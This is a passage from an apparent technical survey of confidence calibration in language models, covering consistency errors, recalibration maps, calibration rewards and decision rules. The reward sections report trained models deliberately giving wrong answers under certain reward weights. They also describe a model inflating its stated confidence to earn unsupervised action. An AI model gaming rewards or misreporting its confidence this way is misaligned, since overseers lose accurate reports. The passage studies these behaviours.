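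Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 kept the same answer across all the orders on only 56% of the 48 questions, and the mini model on 35%. Both chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, rather than the 25% expected from an even spread. The mini model's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, but this is hard to interpret because the confidence intervals overlap. A preference for certain letters wouldn't explain the fall either, since the correct answers were already evenly spread over the four letters.

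Newer models showed a similar pattern in a small test with ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached an agreement of at least 0.8 on 88% of the same 48 questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement questions. Opus's overall accuracy of 58% is low for such a recent model, so faults in the questions or the answer key may explain some of these errors.

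### Errors that no sample contradicts

In the extreme case, every sample repeats the error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected such errors by drawing 15 samples for every question that a model had answered wrongly and keeping the questions on which all 15 gave the same wrong answer. They then measured how well different signals separated these errors from right answers, and did the same for errors on which the samples varied. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

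| Signal | Every sample repeats the error | Samples vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probes on two models | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy's failure follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. When entropy is computed from the same samples used to choose the errors, they all have zero entropy, so a right answer can't look more certain than they do, and the AUROC can't exceed 0.5.

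The other rows are more informative because the way the errors were selected doesn't force those signals to fail. P(True) and the probe also did worse on repeated errors, so the model's judgement and activations provide less evidence of these mistakes. A probe on a second model, given the same question and answer, recovered part of the lost performance.

Across Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of varied errors fell steeply with size, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors, which sampling can't detect, therefore made up a larger share of the errors in larger models. These models all date from 2024, but Althoubi's collision index suggests a similar pattern in newer reasoning models.

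### Where the agreement comes from

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's fixed preference for one wrong answer explains most of the strong agreement among its samples on that answer. If a model chooses a particular wrong option with probability 0.8, about 40 of 50 independent samples will choose it, so strong agreement doesn't require the samples to influence each other.

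To measure how much of the agreement this explains, they took GPT-4.1 runs from Ding's data in which the majority answer was wrong, and estimated the model's preferences on each question from the other runs on that question. They then simulated independent samples with those preferences and divided the simulated agreement by the actual agreement. For example, if the wrong runs had an average agreement of 0.80 and the simulation gave 0.72, the preference would account for 90% of the agreement. The measured shares were 81 to 93% on GPQA and 59 to 78% on AIME.

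The rest may come from differences between runs. Ding's runs used many different prompts, and a prompt can change which wrong answer a model is most likely to give. When Zhang and colleagues let the wrong-answer probabilities vary from run to run in the simulation, it produced more than enough agreement to account for the rest on AIME. They also sampled five open Qwen and Gemma models themselves, using the same procedure throughout. In those samples, fixed probabilities accounted for essentially all the agreement on both benchmarks, as expected, since separate samples from the same model and prompt are independent draws from one distribution.

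More samples therefore can't correct this kind of error. They only measure the wrong distribution more precisely.

Tan and colleagues mention two possible sources of the preference, common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training, but don't settle the question. In multiple choice, the model may also favor certain letters or pick an option that looks right even without the question, as described earlier. Shuffling the options can expose the first problem, and hiding the question can expose the second. Neither test can expose a misconception from the training text, because it leads to the same wrong answer in any format.

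### Errors shared between models

A second model is a natural check on the first, and how much its agreement is worth depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. If their errors are unrelated, they are both right 49% of the time and give the same wrong answer about 3% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right in 94% of cases. Now suppose that they are both wrong on 20% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on two thirds of those. They are both right on 60%, they share a wrong answer on about 13%, and an answer they agree on is right in only about 82% of cases. (These figures are invented.)

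The evidence on how often models share errors is mixed. When Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer to a question in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B repeated that error on only 9.6% of those questions. This low overlap is why Tan and colleagues' second probe could help. In Ding's data, by contrast, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them. Their individual preferences for certain answer letters would have produced about 5 matches. The count was 10 of 14 for Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 12 for Opus 4.7, though the Opus result could be chance. Zhang and colleagues cite a much larger comparison of over 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time.

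The two measurements differ in ways that could explain much of the conflict. Tan and colleagues used open questions, which have many possible wrong answers, and counted an error as shared only if the other model also repeated it in every sample. Ding used questions with three wrong options each and considered only cases in which both models were wrong. Faults in the answer key can also produce false matches, because models that correctly choose D will appear to share an error if the key lists B. All four models missed the same 6 of 46 questions, and on one of these they all chose D where the key lists B.

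### When the right answer is present but not chosen

In other cases, the model gives a wrong answer even though its distribution gives the right one a high probability. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for such cases in Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters, all set to give their most probable reply. They added up the first-token probabilities of all tokens that could begin an accepted wording of the right answer. In one example, where the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, "Saint" had a probability of 0.244, "C" had 0.131 and "St" had 0.115, and with smaller variants the total was about 0.50. But "Mos", the beginning of "Moscow", had 0.312, more than any one of them, so the model began its answer with that token.

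Repeated sampling would expose this error, since about half of the replies would start down the path to the cathedral.

In 16 to 47% of their wrong answers, the instruct models assigned a total probability of at least 0.2 to first tokens of the right answer, and this share rose with model size. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often fail despite knowing the answer. But in about 80% of these cases, the model began with one of the right tokens and then continued differently. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", a high probability for "Adam" may reflect the probability of "Adam Levine" rather than "Adam Smith". The remaining cases, in which the model began with some other token, made up only 2.9 to 10.2% of all errors.

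In those stricter cases, the wrong answer was usually more probable than all the wordings of the right answer combined, especially in large models. Yeom and colleagues divided the probability of the wrong token by the total probability of the right answer's tokens. This ratio averaged 1.13 in the smallest instruct models, 1.45 in the largest Llama and 1.65 in the largest Qwen. The cathedral example, in which the right answer ranks below the wrong one only because its probability is split between wordings, is more typical of small models and base models.

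Training may contribute to this. In the strict cases, the wrong token's probability rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen instruct models, but stayed near 0.30 in base models of every size. Reward training can sharpen a model's distribution, which could explain the difference, but instruct models also differ from base models in other ways.

### Why consistency is still evidence

Consistency is still useful evidence, though inconclusive. Agreement was associated with correctness in all of Ding's comparisons, but how strongly it indicates a correct answer depends on the model and the questions, so a user needs some questions with known answers to measure this.

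Disagreement is also easier to interpret than agreement. If a question has only one right answer and the most common answer makes up 40% of the samples, at least 60% of the samples must be wrong, whichever answer is right. Ding's table implies that entries with agreement below 0.8 were wrong roughly 60 to 70% of the time for all four GPT-4.1 variants. At high agreement, the error rate ranged from 28 to 50%, so a user who saw only the agreement could rely more on low agreement as a warning than on high agreement as reassurance.

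Coherence tests can also help compare forecasters before anyone knows what will happen. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka and colleagues asked forecasting systems for probabilities of logically related events and measured how much a trader could earn from the contradictions. Systems with fewer contradictions tended to get better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. This is probably because knowledge and careful reasoning improve both consistency and accuracy, so the result doesn't show that removing contradictions would make a system's forecasts more accurate.

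Training a system to pass consistency tests could also weaken the connection between consistency and accuracy. For example, a system that gives a probability of 0.5 for every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself about a claim and its negation, but its forecasts are useless.

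## How calibration is improved

Consistency tests can't detect an error that a model makes every time, so correcting its probabilities usually requires questions with known answers. Developers can use those answers to fit a function that adjusts the probabilities without changing the model, or to train the model further.

### Recalibration maps

A recalibration map takes the probabilities read out of a model and returns new ones. The common maps are older than today's language models. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared several of them on image and document classifiers, and the simplest, temperature scaling, was often the best. For an answer distribution $\pi$, it is

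$$\pi'_k=\frac{\pi_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j\pi_j^{1/T}}$$

This has the same form as the sampling formula, but it acts on whole answers after sampling, so it doesn't change the model's replies. For the Australian distribution with $T=3$, the cube roots of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 are about 0.84, 0.70 and 0.37, which add up to 1.92. Dividing by that total gives Sydney 0.44, Canberra 0.37 and Melbourne 0.19. Temperature scaling can lower the probability of Sydney but can't move Canberra above it at any $T$, because taking a root never changes which of two numbers is larger.

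The only number to fit is $T$. Guo and colleagues choose the value with the best average logarithmic score on labelled questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead minimises the calibration error, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions in a four-option format. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) does the same with two-option questions about latitude. It gets $T=3.3$ for Gemma 3 12B, which lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.80.

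*Causal Evidence* also states that temperature scaling can't affect AUROC because it keeps the confidences in the same order. This is guaranteed only when each question has two possible answers. Suppose one question has the distribution (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) and another has (0.48, 0.48, 0.04). At $T=3$ the top probabilities become 0.39 and 0.41, so the order reverses.

Platt scaling adjusts a single confidence $c$ with two fitted numbers, $a$ and $b$:

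$$c'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\ell+b)}},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

With $a=1/T$ and $b=0$, this is temperature scaling for a right-or-wrong question. Adding $b$ matters when a model is badly overconfident. If answers given with 0.90 confidence are right only 35% of the time, temperature scaling can lower their confidence toward 0.50 but no further, whereas $a=1$ and $b=-2.82$ give 0.35. A positive $a$ keeps the confidences in the same order, and *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found a positive $a$ in all 22 combinations of model and task.

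Isotonic regression has no fixed formula. It looks for the function $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_i\bigl(f(c_i)-y_i\bigr)^2\quad\text{with } f \text{ never decreasing}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The result is a staircase. Suppose a model gives 20 answers at each of the confidences 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and 8, 13 and 11 of them are right. The shares are 0.40, 0.65 and 0.55. Since the last step would go down, the method merges the last two groups and gives both $24/40=0.60$. A staircase can follow any rising curve, but with few labels many of its steps reflect chance, and merging groups discards some discrimination.

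Dirichlet calibration, from Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, adjusts the whole distribution at once:

$$\pi'=\operatorname{softmax}(W\ln\pi+b)$$

Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each entry and divides each result by their sum. For $K$ answers, $W$ is a $K\times K$ table and $b$ is a list of $K$ numbers. The off-diagonal entries of $W$ let the probability of one answer influence that of another, and $b$ can favour the same answer on every question. This only makes sense if all questions share the same possible answers, such as ratings from 0 to 4, because a map that moves probability from Sydney to Canberra is useless for a question about Peru.

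| Map | Numbers to fit | Can it change the top answer? | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | No | The correct answer, or right/wrong marks for a single confidence |
| Platt scaling | 2 | No, if $a>0$ and all candidates share one map | Right/wrong marks |
| Isotonic regression | Depends on the data | Yes, if each answer class has its own staircase | Right/wrong marks |
| Dirichlet calibration | $K^2+K$ | Yes | The correct answer, from a fixed set |

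Tomov and colleagues used Dirichlet calibration on models that rate a text for both helpfulness and correctness. The models gave the two criteria the same score far more often than the reference ratings did. Calibration brought the correlation between the two scores closer to the real one, a correction for which temperature scaling has no parameter. In these tests, Dirichlet calibration also usually led to better final answers than temperature scaling.

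Calibration methods with more parameters need more labelled examples. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, Guo and colleagues lowered one network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, which has as many parameters as Dirichlet calibration, raised the error to 25.5% when they used 5,000 labelled images to fit its 10,100 parameters.

### When the questions change

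A calibration map adjusts a model's stated confidence to match its accuracy on one set of questions, and it can make calibration worse on others. If a model's answers to medical questions are right 60% of the time when it states 0.90 confidence, a map fitted to those questions changes 0.90 to 0.60. If its geography answers are right 85% of the time at 0.90, the same map moves its confidence further from its accuracy.

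No method can guarantee to repair calibration on new questions without labels from those questions. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove this with two hypothetical sets of new questions that look identical and get identical scores from the model, although 25% of the answers are right in one set and 75% in the other. Any procedure without labels must give both sets the same confidence, which will be off by at least 0.25 on one of them.

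They also measured how well maps transfer, using language models as judges. Each judge read a question, a small model's answer and a reference, and stated the probability that the answer was right. There were eight tasks with 40 questions each, including school mathematics, summaries and program code. Afrin and Shihab fitted a map on 24 questions from one task and applied it to 24 from another. For comparison, they fitted maps on 16 labelled questions from the new task itself. With eight small judges, this gave 448 transfers:

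| Map | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Transfers that made the score worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | One other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | One other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature | All other tasks together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 questions from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 questions from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

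Temperature scaling transferred best, but the judges' average Brier score was 0.414 before scaling. Replacing every probability with 0.5 would have lowered it to 0.25, and that improvement of 0.164 is nearly as large as the best in the table. Much of the gain may therefore come from moving useless probabilities toward 0.5. Platt scaling can move them past 0.5. If 90% of answers are right on the task used for fitting, $b$ can push confidences toward 0.90, which worsens calibration on a task where only 20% are right.

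Platt maps fitted on another task did more harm to models that started with better scores (lower is better). Four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters started from 0.299, and these maps made 55% of their transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started from 0.232, and maps from another task raised its score by 0.052 on average, while Platt maps fitted on 16 questions from the new task lowered it by 0.052 and never made it worse. The size of the harm elsewhere is uncertain, because the Claude result covers a single strong model with few questions per task, and the tasks differ more than two kinds of trivia would.

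A drop in accuracy between tasks was a poor predictor of whether a calibration map would fail. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different small model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab conclude that a few labels from the new task are better used to fit a new map than to test the old one. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) likewise uses a separate fit for every model and every new dataset.

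### When the prompt or the model changes

A calibration map can become inaccurate when the prompt changes, even if the questions stay the same. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the same answers had far higher token probabilities after the prompt that had produced them than after the question alone, so a map fitted under either prompt would be badly wrong under the other.

A new model version changes both how often the answers are right and how confident they sound. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether a confidence estimator still works after such a change. It trains a companion model, CoCal, to estimate the main model's chance of being right. When CoCal learned from one stage of the main model's training and judged another, its calibration error was between 0.092 and 0.119 and its AUROC was between 0.869 and 0.893. CoCal could transfer less well when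 a different training method had changed the main model's internal representations more. Successive releases usually differ more than two training stages do, so these figures are probably optimistic for a new release.

### A reward for honest confidence

Recalibration maps leave the model unchanged. The alternative is to train the model to output better confidences, which the usual reward for correct answers doesn't do. Suppose the model's answer is right with probability $p$ and it outputs a confidence $q$. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is $p$ regardless of $q$, so the model gets the same expected reward whether it always outputs 0.99 or outputs the true probability $p$.

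Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$, so the expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=p-\bigl[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals its probability $p$ of being right, and it is then $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model is still rewarded for choosing the answer more likely to be right. An answer with a 0.60 chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.12 for one with a 0.35 chance.

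The correctness term is essential because, with the squared error alone, an honest report on the first answer would score $-0.60\times0.40=-0.24$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would score 0. The weights matter too. If the squared error is multiplied by $k$, an honest report scores $p-kp(1-p)$ on average. For $k=2$ this is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores higher on those questions.

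### What the reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. For each question, they removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They tested the model on held-out HotpotQA questions and six other question sets. The classifier in the table is a second model they trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

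| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

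The AUROC is stronger evidence of improvement than the fall in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. A model that always stated 62% confidence on HotpotQA would also have a calibration error near 0, but its AUROC would be 0.50. Its Brier score would be $0.62\times0.38\approx0.24$, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. On the other six sets, the reward also did better than the classifier, although an error of 0.21 is still large.

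The results on mathematics were more mixed. The new reward lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy, but the classifier also reached 0.10 and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). Brief training on written examples of uncertainty analysis before the reward training closed the AUROC gap but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

The reward had a much larger effect than the instructions. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained for correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without writing such an analysis. Outside HotpotQA, the confidences this second model gave to incompatible answers still often summed to more than 1.

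### Later tests of the reward

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked whether models learn to answer wrongly on purpose when the weights allow it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. Questions are harder when the answer depends on a removed paragraph.

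| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results closely match the derivation. Training on the squared error alone drove accuracy to zero, and doubling its weight reduced accuracy at every level of difficulty. Accuracy fell most in percentage points on the medium questions, but most in relative terms on the hard ones, where the chance of a right answer is most often below one half. By the end of training, such models sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Some users might prefer that to a doubtful answer, but here the threshold for replying "Unknown" resulted from the weights in the training objective, and nobody had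 chosen it.

However, knowing what a reward incentivises isn't enough to predict what training will do. The doubled weight had almost no effect on one set of mathematics problems, BigMath, but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, DeepMath. A different reward, which in theory never favours wrong answers, also reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. Damani and colleagues' reward reduced accuracy on those problems by about two percentage points. Results were largely similar for the small Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models also tested, but the experiments included no model larger than 4 billion parameters.

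*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward. *CALIBER* (2026) has the model state one confidence before its reasoning and another after it. On GPQA and TriviaQA, neither of which it had trained on, it had a lower calibration error than the best single-confidence method at both sizes tested, 7 and 30 billion parameters. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also tested models on a different dataset from the one used in training, with a method called CALM. It reports that after training on PopQA, a set of factual questions, CALM had an average calibration error of 0.067 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.085 for ordinary preference training. Label smoothing, a common alternative that trains a model toward slightly less than full certainty, had errors as high as 1.0 after the same change of dataset.

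The derivation also assumes that a stated confidence affects only the score. Suppose a system lets the model act without supervision whenever it states at least 0.80, and acting earns a bonus. If the true chance of success is 0.60, stating 0.80 lowers the expected score by only $(0.80-0.60)^2=0.04$, so any larger bonus gives the model a reason to exaggerate. At a true chance of 0.79, almost any bonus is enough. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves a general version, in which a heavier penalty brings the stated confidence closer to the true chance but no weighting fully removes the conflict.

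Forecasting adds another problem, because each event has only one outcome. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) finds that adding the Brier score to a correctness reward improves both accuracy and calibration. It also warns that rewarding a forecast based on that single outcome can train a model to reason toward whatever happened, even if a 30% forecast had been reasonable.

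### Learning from marked answers

Developers can also train a confidence estimator without changing how the model answers. The model answers a set of questions, someone marks the answers, and an estimator $f$ learns to predict the marks by minimising the average of

$$-\bigl[y\ln f+(1-y)\ln(1-f)\bigr]$$

This is the logarithmic score, so the best prediction is the true probability that the answer is correct. Unlike a recalibration map, the estimator also takes the question and answer as input, so it can assign different probabilities to two answers with the same stated confidence of 0.90. Training can therefore improve discrimination as well as calibration.

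An early study from 2022 trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that prompting alone isn't enough and that training on about a thousand graded answers gives useful confidences. The models in both studies are now out of date, but later studies support the approach. Damani and colleagues' classifier, an estimator of this type, raised the AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.50 to 0.66, though only to 0.58 on the other six datasets.

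That weaker transfer may come from training on a single, finished model. CoCal instead learns from answers the main model gave at several stages of its training, when it was making different mistakes. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* found that CoCal's advantage over both an estimator trained afterwards and methods that train the answering model itself to state a confidence widened when the methods moved from mathematics to factual questions. A separate estimator also gives the main model no incentive to answer wrongly, because the confidence score doesn't affect the main model's reward. However, it requires training and running a second model.

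### Training on the model's own majority

Marked answers are expensive, so some methods use the model's agreement with itself as a substitute. One samples several replies, finds the most frequent answer and rewards every reply that gives it. For the Australian question, the 12 replies naming Sydney would each earn 1 and the 7 naming Canberra would earn 0.

The calibrated model in the earlier example splits each of 100 questions 0.60 to 0.40 between two answers, so a single reply is right 52% of the time. If training on the majority answer continues until the model always gives its top answer, a single reply is right 60% of the time, which matches the accuracy of majority voting. But the model's confidence is now 1.00, so its calibration error is 0.40. On the 40 questions where the majority answer is wrong, the model no longer produces the right answer. Training with an answer key would have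 rewarded the right answer on those questions whenever the model produced it.

Whether such training helps therefore depends on how often the majority answer is right. The reasoning models in Althoubi's study were right about 96% of the time on MATH-500, so most rewards would go to right answers. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong on 52% of the GPQA entries, so the rewards would strengthen a wrong answer slightly more often than a right one. These are calculations from the models' answers, not results of training on them. Errors that all 15 samples repeat are the hardest for training to correct, because every reply earns the full reward.

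Using agreement as a target for confidence is safer than using it as a reward for answers, because it leaves the answers unchanged. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement instead of labels to calibrate a confidence score that needs only one reply at inference. When the language of the mathematics problems changed between fitting and testing, its best version had an average calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. A version that relied on token probabilities was less robust and did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when the type of mathematics changed.

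Training confidence to match the agreement among repeated samples can make a low-compute estimate nearly as informative as sampling, but it also reproduces sampling's errors. If a model answers "Sydney" in 20 out of 20 samples when asked for Australia's capital, the training will produce high confidence in Sydney. Distractor normalisation also works without labels and can lower that confidence if the model assigns high confidence to Canberra too, but it can't establish which city is the capital.

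### Better calibration and better knowledge

All the recalibration maps, and most of the training described here, are meant to match confidence to the information the model already has. A map can't separate a right answer from a wrong one if both come with the same distribution. Adding an encyclopedia article on Australia to the prompt gives the model information it lacked, and could raise the number of replies that say Canberra from 7 in 20 to 19 in 20.

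In the HotpotQA experiment by Tan, Lin and colleagues, changing the reward from correctness alone to correctness minus squared error moved accuracy by less than one percentage point at each level of difficulty. Accuracy varied much more between levels. With the second reward, it was 20.3% on the hard questions and 63.2% on the easy ones, where the needed text was more likely to be present. A perfectly calibrated model would state about 20% confidence on the hard questions, which is a useful warning, but it would still need the missing paragraphs to find the answer.

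A recalibration map can also become harmful when the model's answers improve. Suppose a model always states 0.90 confidence but is right 40% of the time, so the map changes 0.90 to 0.40. If a search tool then raises the model's accuracy to 85%, the corrected confidence of 0.40 is 45 percentage points too low, while the original 0.90 is only 5 points too high.

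## Choosing an answer from the distribution

Most users want one answer rather than a list of probabilities. The most probable answer is sure to be the best choice only if all mistakes are equally bad.

### How the cost of mistakes changes the choice

Suppose a model grades an essay from 0 to 4, and its repeated samples give the five grades probabilities of 0.35, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.20. If only the exact grade counts, the best choice is 0, because no other grade is as likely to be right. Now suppose that missing by three points is three times as bad as missing by one. The expected error of 0 is

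$$0.05\times1+0.15\times2+0.25\times3+0.20\times4=1.90$$

and the expected error of 2 is

$$0.35\times2+0.05\times1+0.25\times1+0.20\times2=1.40$$

The other three grades have expected errors of 1.50 or more, so 2 is now the best choice, although the model gives it a probability of only 0.15.

This procedure is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. If the loss $d(k,a)$ is the cost of answering $a$ when the true answer is $k$, the choice is

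$$\hat a(\pi)=\arg\min_a\sum_k\pi_k\,d(k,a)$$

The task determines the loss. Exact-match loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the expected loss of answering $a$ is $1-\pi_a$ and the best choice is the most probable answer. With absolute error, the best choice is the median grade. With squared error, it is the grade closest to the mean. The mean here is 1.90, so the choice is again 2. If a question asks for a list and each missing or extra item adds one point to the loss, the best list contains every item with a probability above one half.

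### Voting, greedy decoding and single replies

Majority voting is MBR decoding with exact-match loss, using each answer's share of the samples to estimate its probability. It would therefore usually give the essay a 0, however serious a large error would be.

When only exact matches count and the model's whole distribution is calibrated, a vote is right more often than a single random reply. In the earlier example, the vote was right 60% of the time and the single reply 52%.

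Greedy decoding needs only one reply, and it gives the same answer as a large vote when the most likely string belongs to the top answer class. This always holds if every answer is a single token and the model writes nothing before it. The two can differ when an answer has several wordings, as in the example where the most likely reply names Canberra but Sydney has the higher total probability. They can also differ when the model reasons first, because greedy decoding follows one chain of reasoning, which may not lead to the most common answer.

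Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, tested greedy decoding in a favourable case, on questions about images whose answers are mostly a letter, a number or a single word. With the small model Qwen2.5-VL 3B, greedy decoding answered 83.1% of a set of chart questions correctly, and the best of six sampling methods answered 81.1% correctly. In 24 of 27 comparisons, covering three models, three question sets and three temperatures, greedy decoding beat the best sampling method by more than the variation between runs.

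Chen and colleagues also prove conditions under which greedy decoding is at least as accurate as sampling. One condition is, roughly, that the top answer's lead in probability exceeds the model's calibration errors. The clearest exception in their tests is consistent with this. LLaVA 1.5, a 2023 model whose top answers were poorly calibrated, scored 0.9 percentage points higher with one sampling method than with greedy decoding on one question set. The proof compares greedy decoding with a single sampled reply, not with voting, so it doesn't show when greedy decoding is a good substitute for a vote.

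With a reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-Thinking 4B, sampling the reasoning as usual and using greedy decoding only for the final answer changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +2.9 points. We would expect small changes if the reasoning has already mostly determined the answer.

### Calibrating before choosing

The expected losses above come from the model's own probabilities, so miscalibration can lead to the wrong choice. To correct for this, Tomov and colleagues use 20 replies to estimate the distribution $q$ over the task's possible answers, such as the grades 0 to 4. They then adjust $q$ with a recalibration map and choose the answer with the lowest expected loss under the adjusted distribution.

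The ideal map $f$ would return the share of questions on which each answer is true, among all the questions for which the model gives the distribution $q$. Suppose that the essays with the distribution above really deserve the grades 0 to 4 in shares of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.15. The expected error is then 0.95 for a grade of 2 and 0.75 for a grade of 3, so the best choice changes from 2 to 3.

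A known theorem from decision theory states that no rule based on $q$ alone can have a lower average loss than this procedure with the ideal map. If $Y$ is the true answer, then for every loss $d$ and every rule $\delta$ that turns a distribution into an answer,

$$\mathbb E\,\bigl[d\bigl(Y,\hat a(f(q))\bigr)\bigr]\;\le\;\mathbb E\,\bigl[d\bigl(Y,\delta(q)\bigr)\bigr]$$

To prove this, we sort the questions into groups with the same $q$. A rule that uses only $q$ must give the same answer to every question in a group. Answer $k$ is correct for a fraction $f(q)_k$ of the group, so the average loss of answer $a$ there is $\sum_k f(q)_k\,d(k,a)$. MBR decoding picks the $a$ that minimizes this sum, so no other such rule has a lower average loss in any group, or overall.

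The map doesn't depend on the loss, so a user can change how heavily mistakes are penalized and keep the same map. But the theorem covers only rules based solely on the distribution. A rule that also used the text of the essay, the model's activations or a second model's output could do better.

It also covers only the average loss. On Helpsteer, a set of model-written replies that a second model rates from 0 to 4, the fitted map never led to a rating of 4, because a rating of 3 had a lower average error on the replies that the model would have rated 4. Every reply that deserved a 4 therefore got the wrong rating, although the average error fell.

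Nobody has the ideal map, because twenty samples over five grades can produce 10,626 different distributions, too many to collect labels for each. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee anything about a fitted map. Tomov and colleagues fit theirs with Dirichlet calibration, which assumes a simple formula for the map, and test it on held-out questions.

### Measuring what miscalibration costs

Task calibration error (TCE) is the average loss that the ideal map would save:

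$$\text{TCE}=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_k f(q)_k\,d\bigl(k,\hat a(q)\bigr)-\sum_k f(q)_k\,d\bigl(k,\hat a(f(q))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

For the essays, it is $0.95-0.75=0.20$ grade points. It has the same units as the loss, unlike the expected calibration error (ECE).

Either ECE or TCE can be zero when the other is not. A model that gives its top answers a probability of 0.90 and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30. With exact-match loss, its TCE is zero, because no other answer is right more often. Now suppose a model always gives three fixed options the probabilities (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), and the options are correct 40%, 10% and 50% of the time. Its top answer is right as often as its confidence implies, so the ECE is zero. But always choosing the third option would raise accuracy from 40% to 50%, so the TCE is 0.10.

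Tomov and colleagues found that TCE correlated strongly with the improvement from recalibration across four models, while ECE was mostly uncorrelated with it. The strong correlation is partly expected, because TCE is by definition the largest improvement that recalibration can achieve, and both are computed from the same answer key. The TCE estimates are also rough because they group similar distributions into bins. For Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, the estimated TCE was 4.0 percentage points, but recalibration raised accuracy by 9.6 points, so the estimate was too low. A second estimation method gave 12.9 points.

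### What recalibration gained

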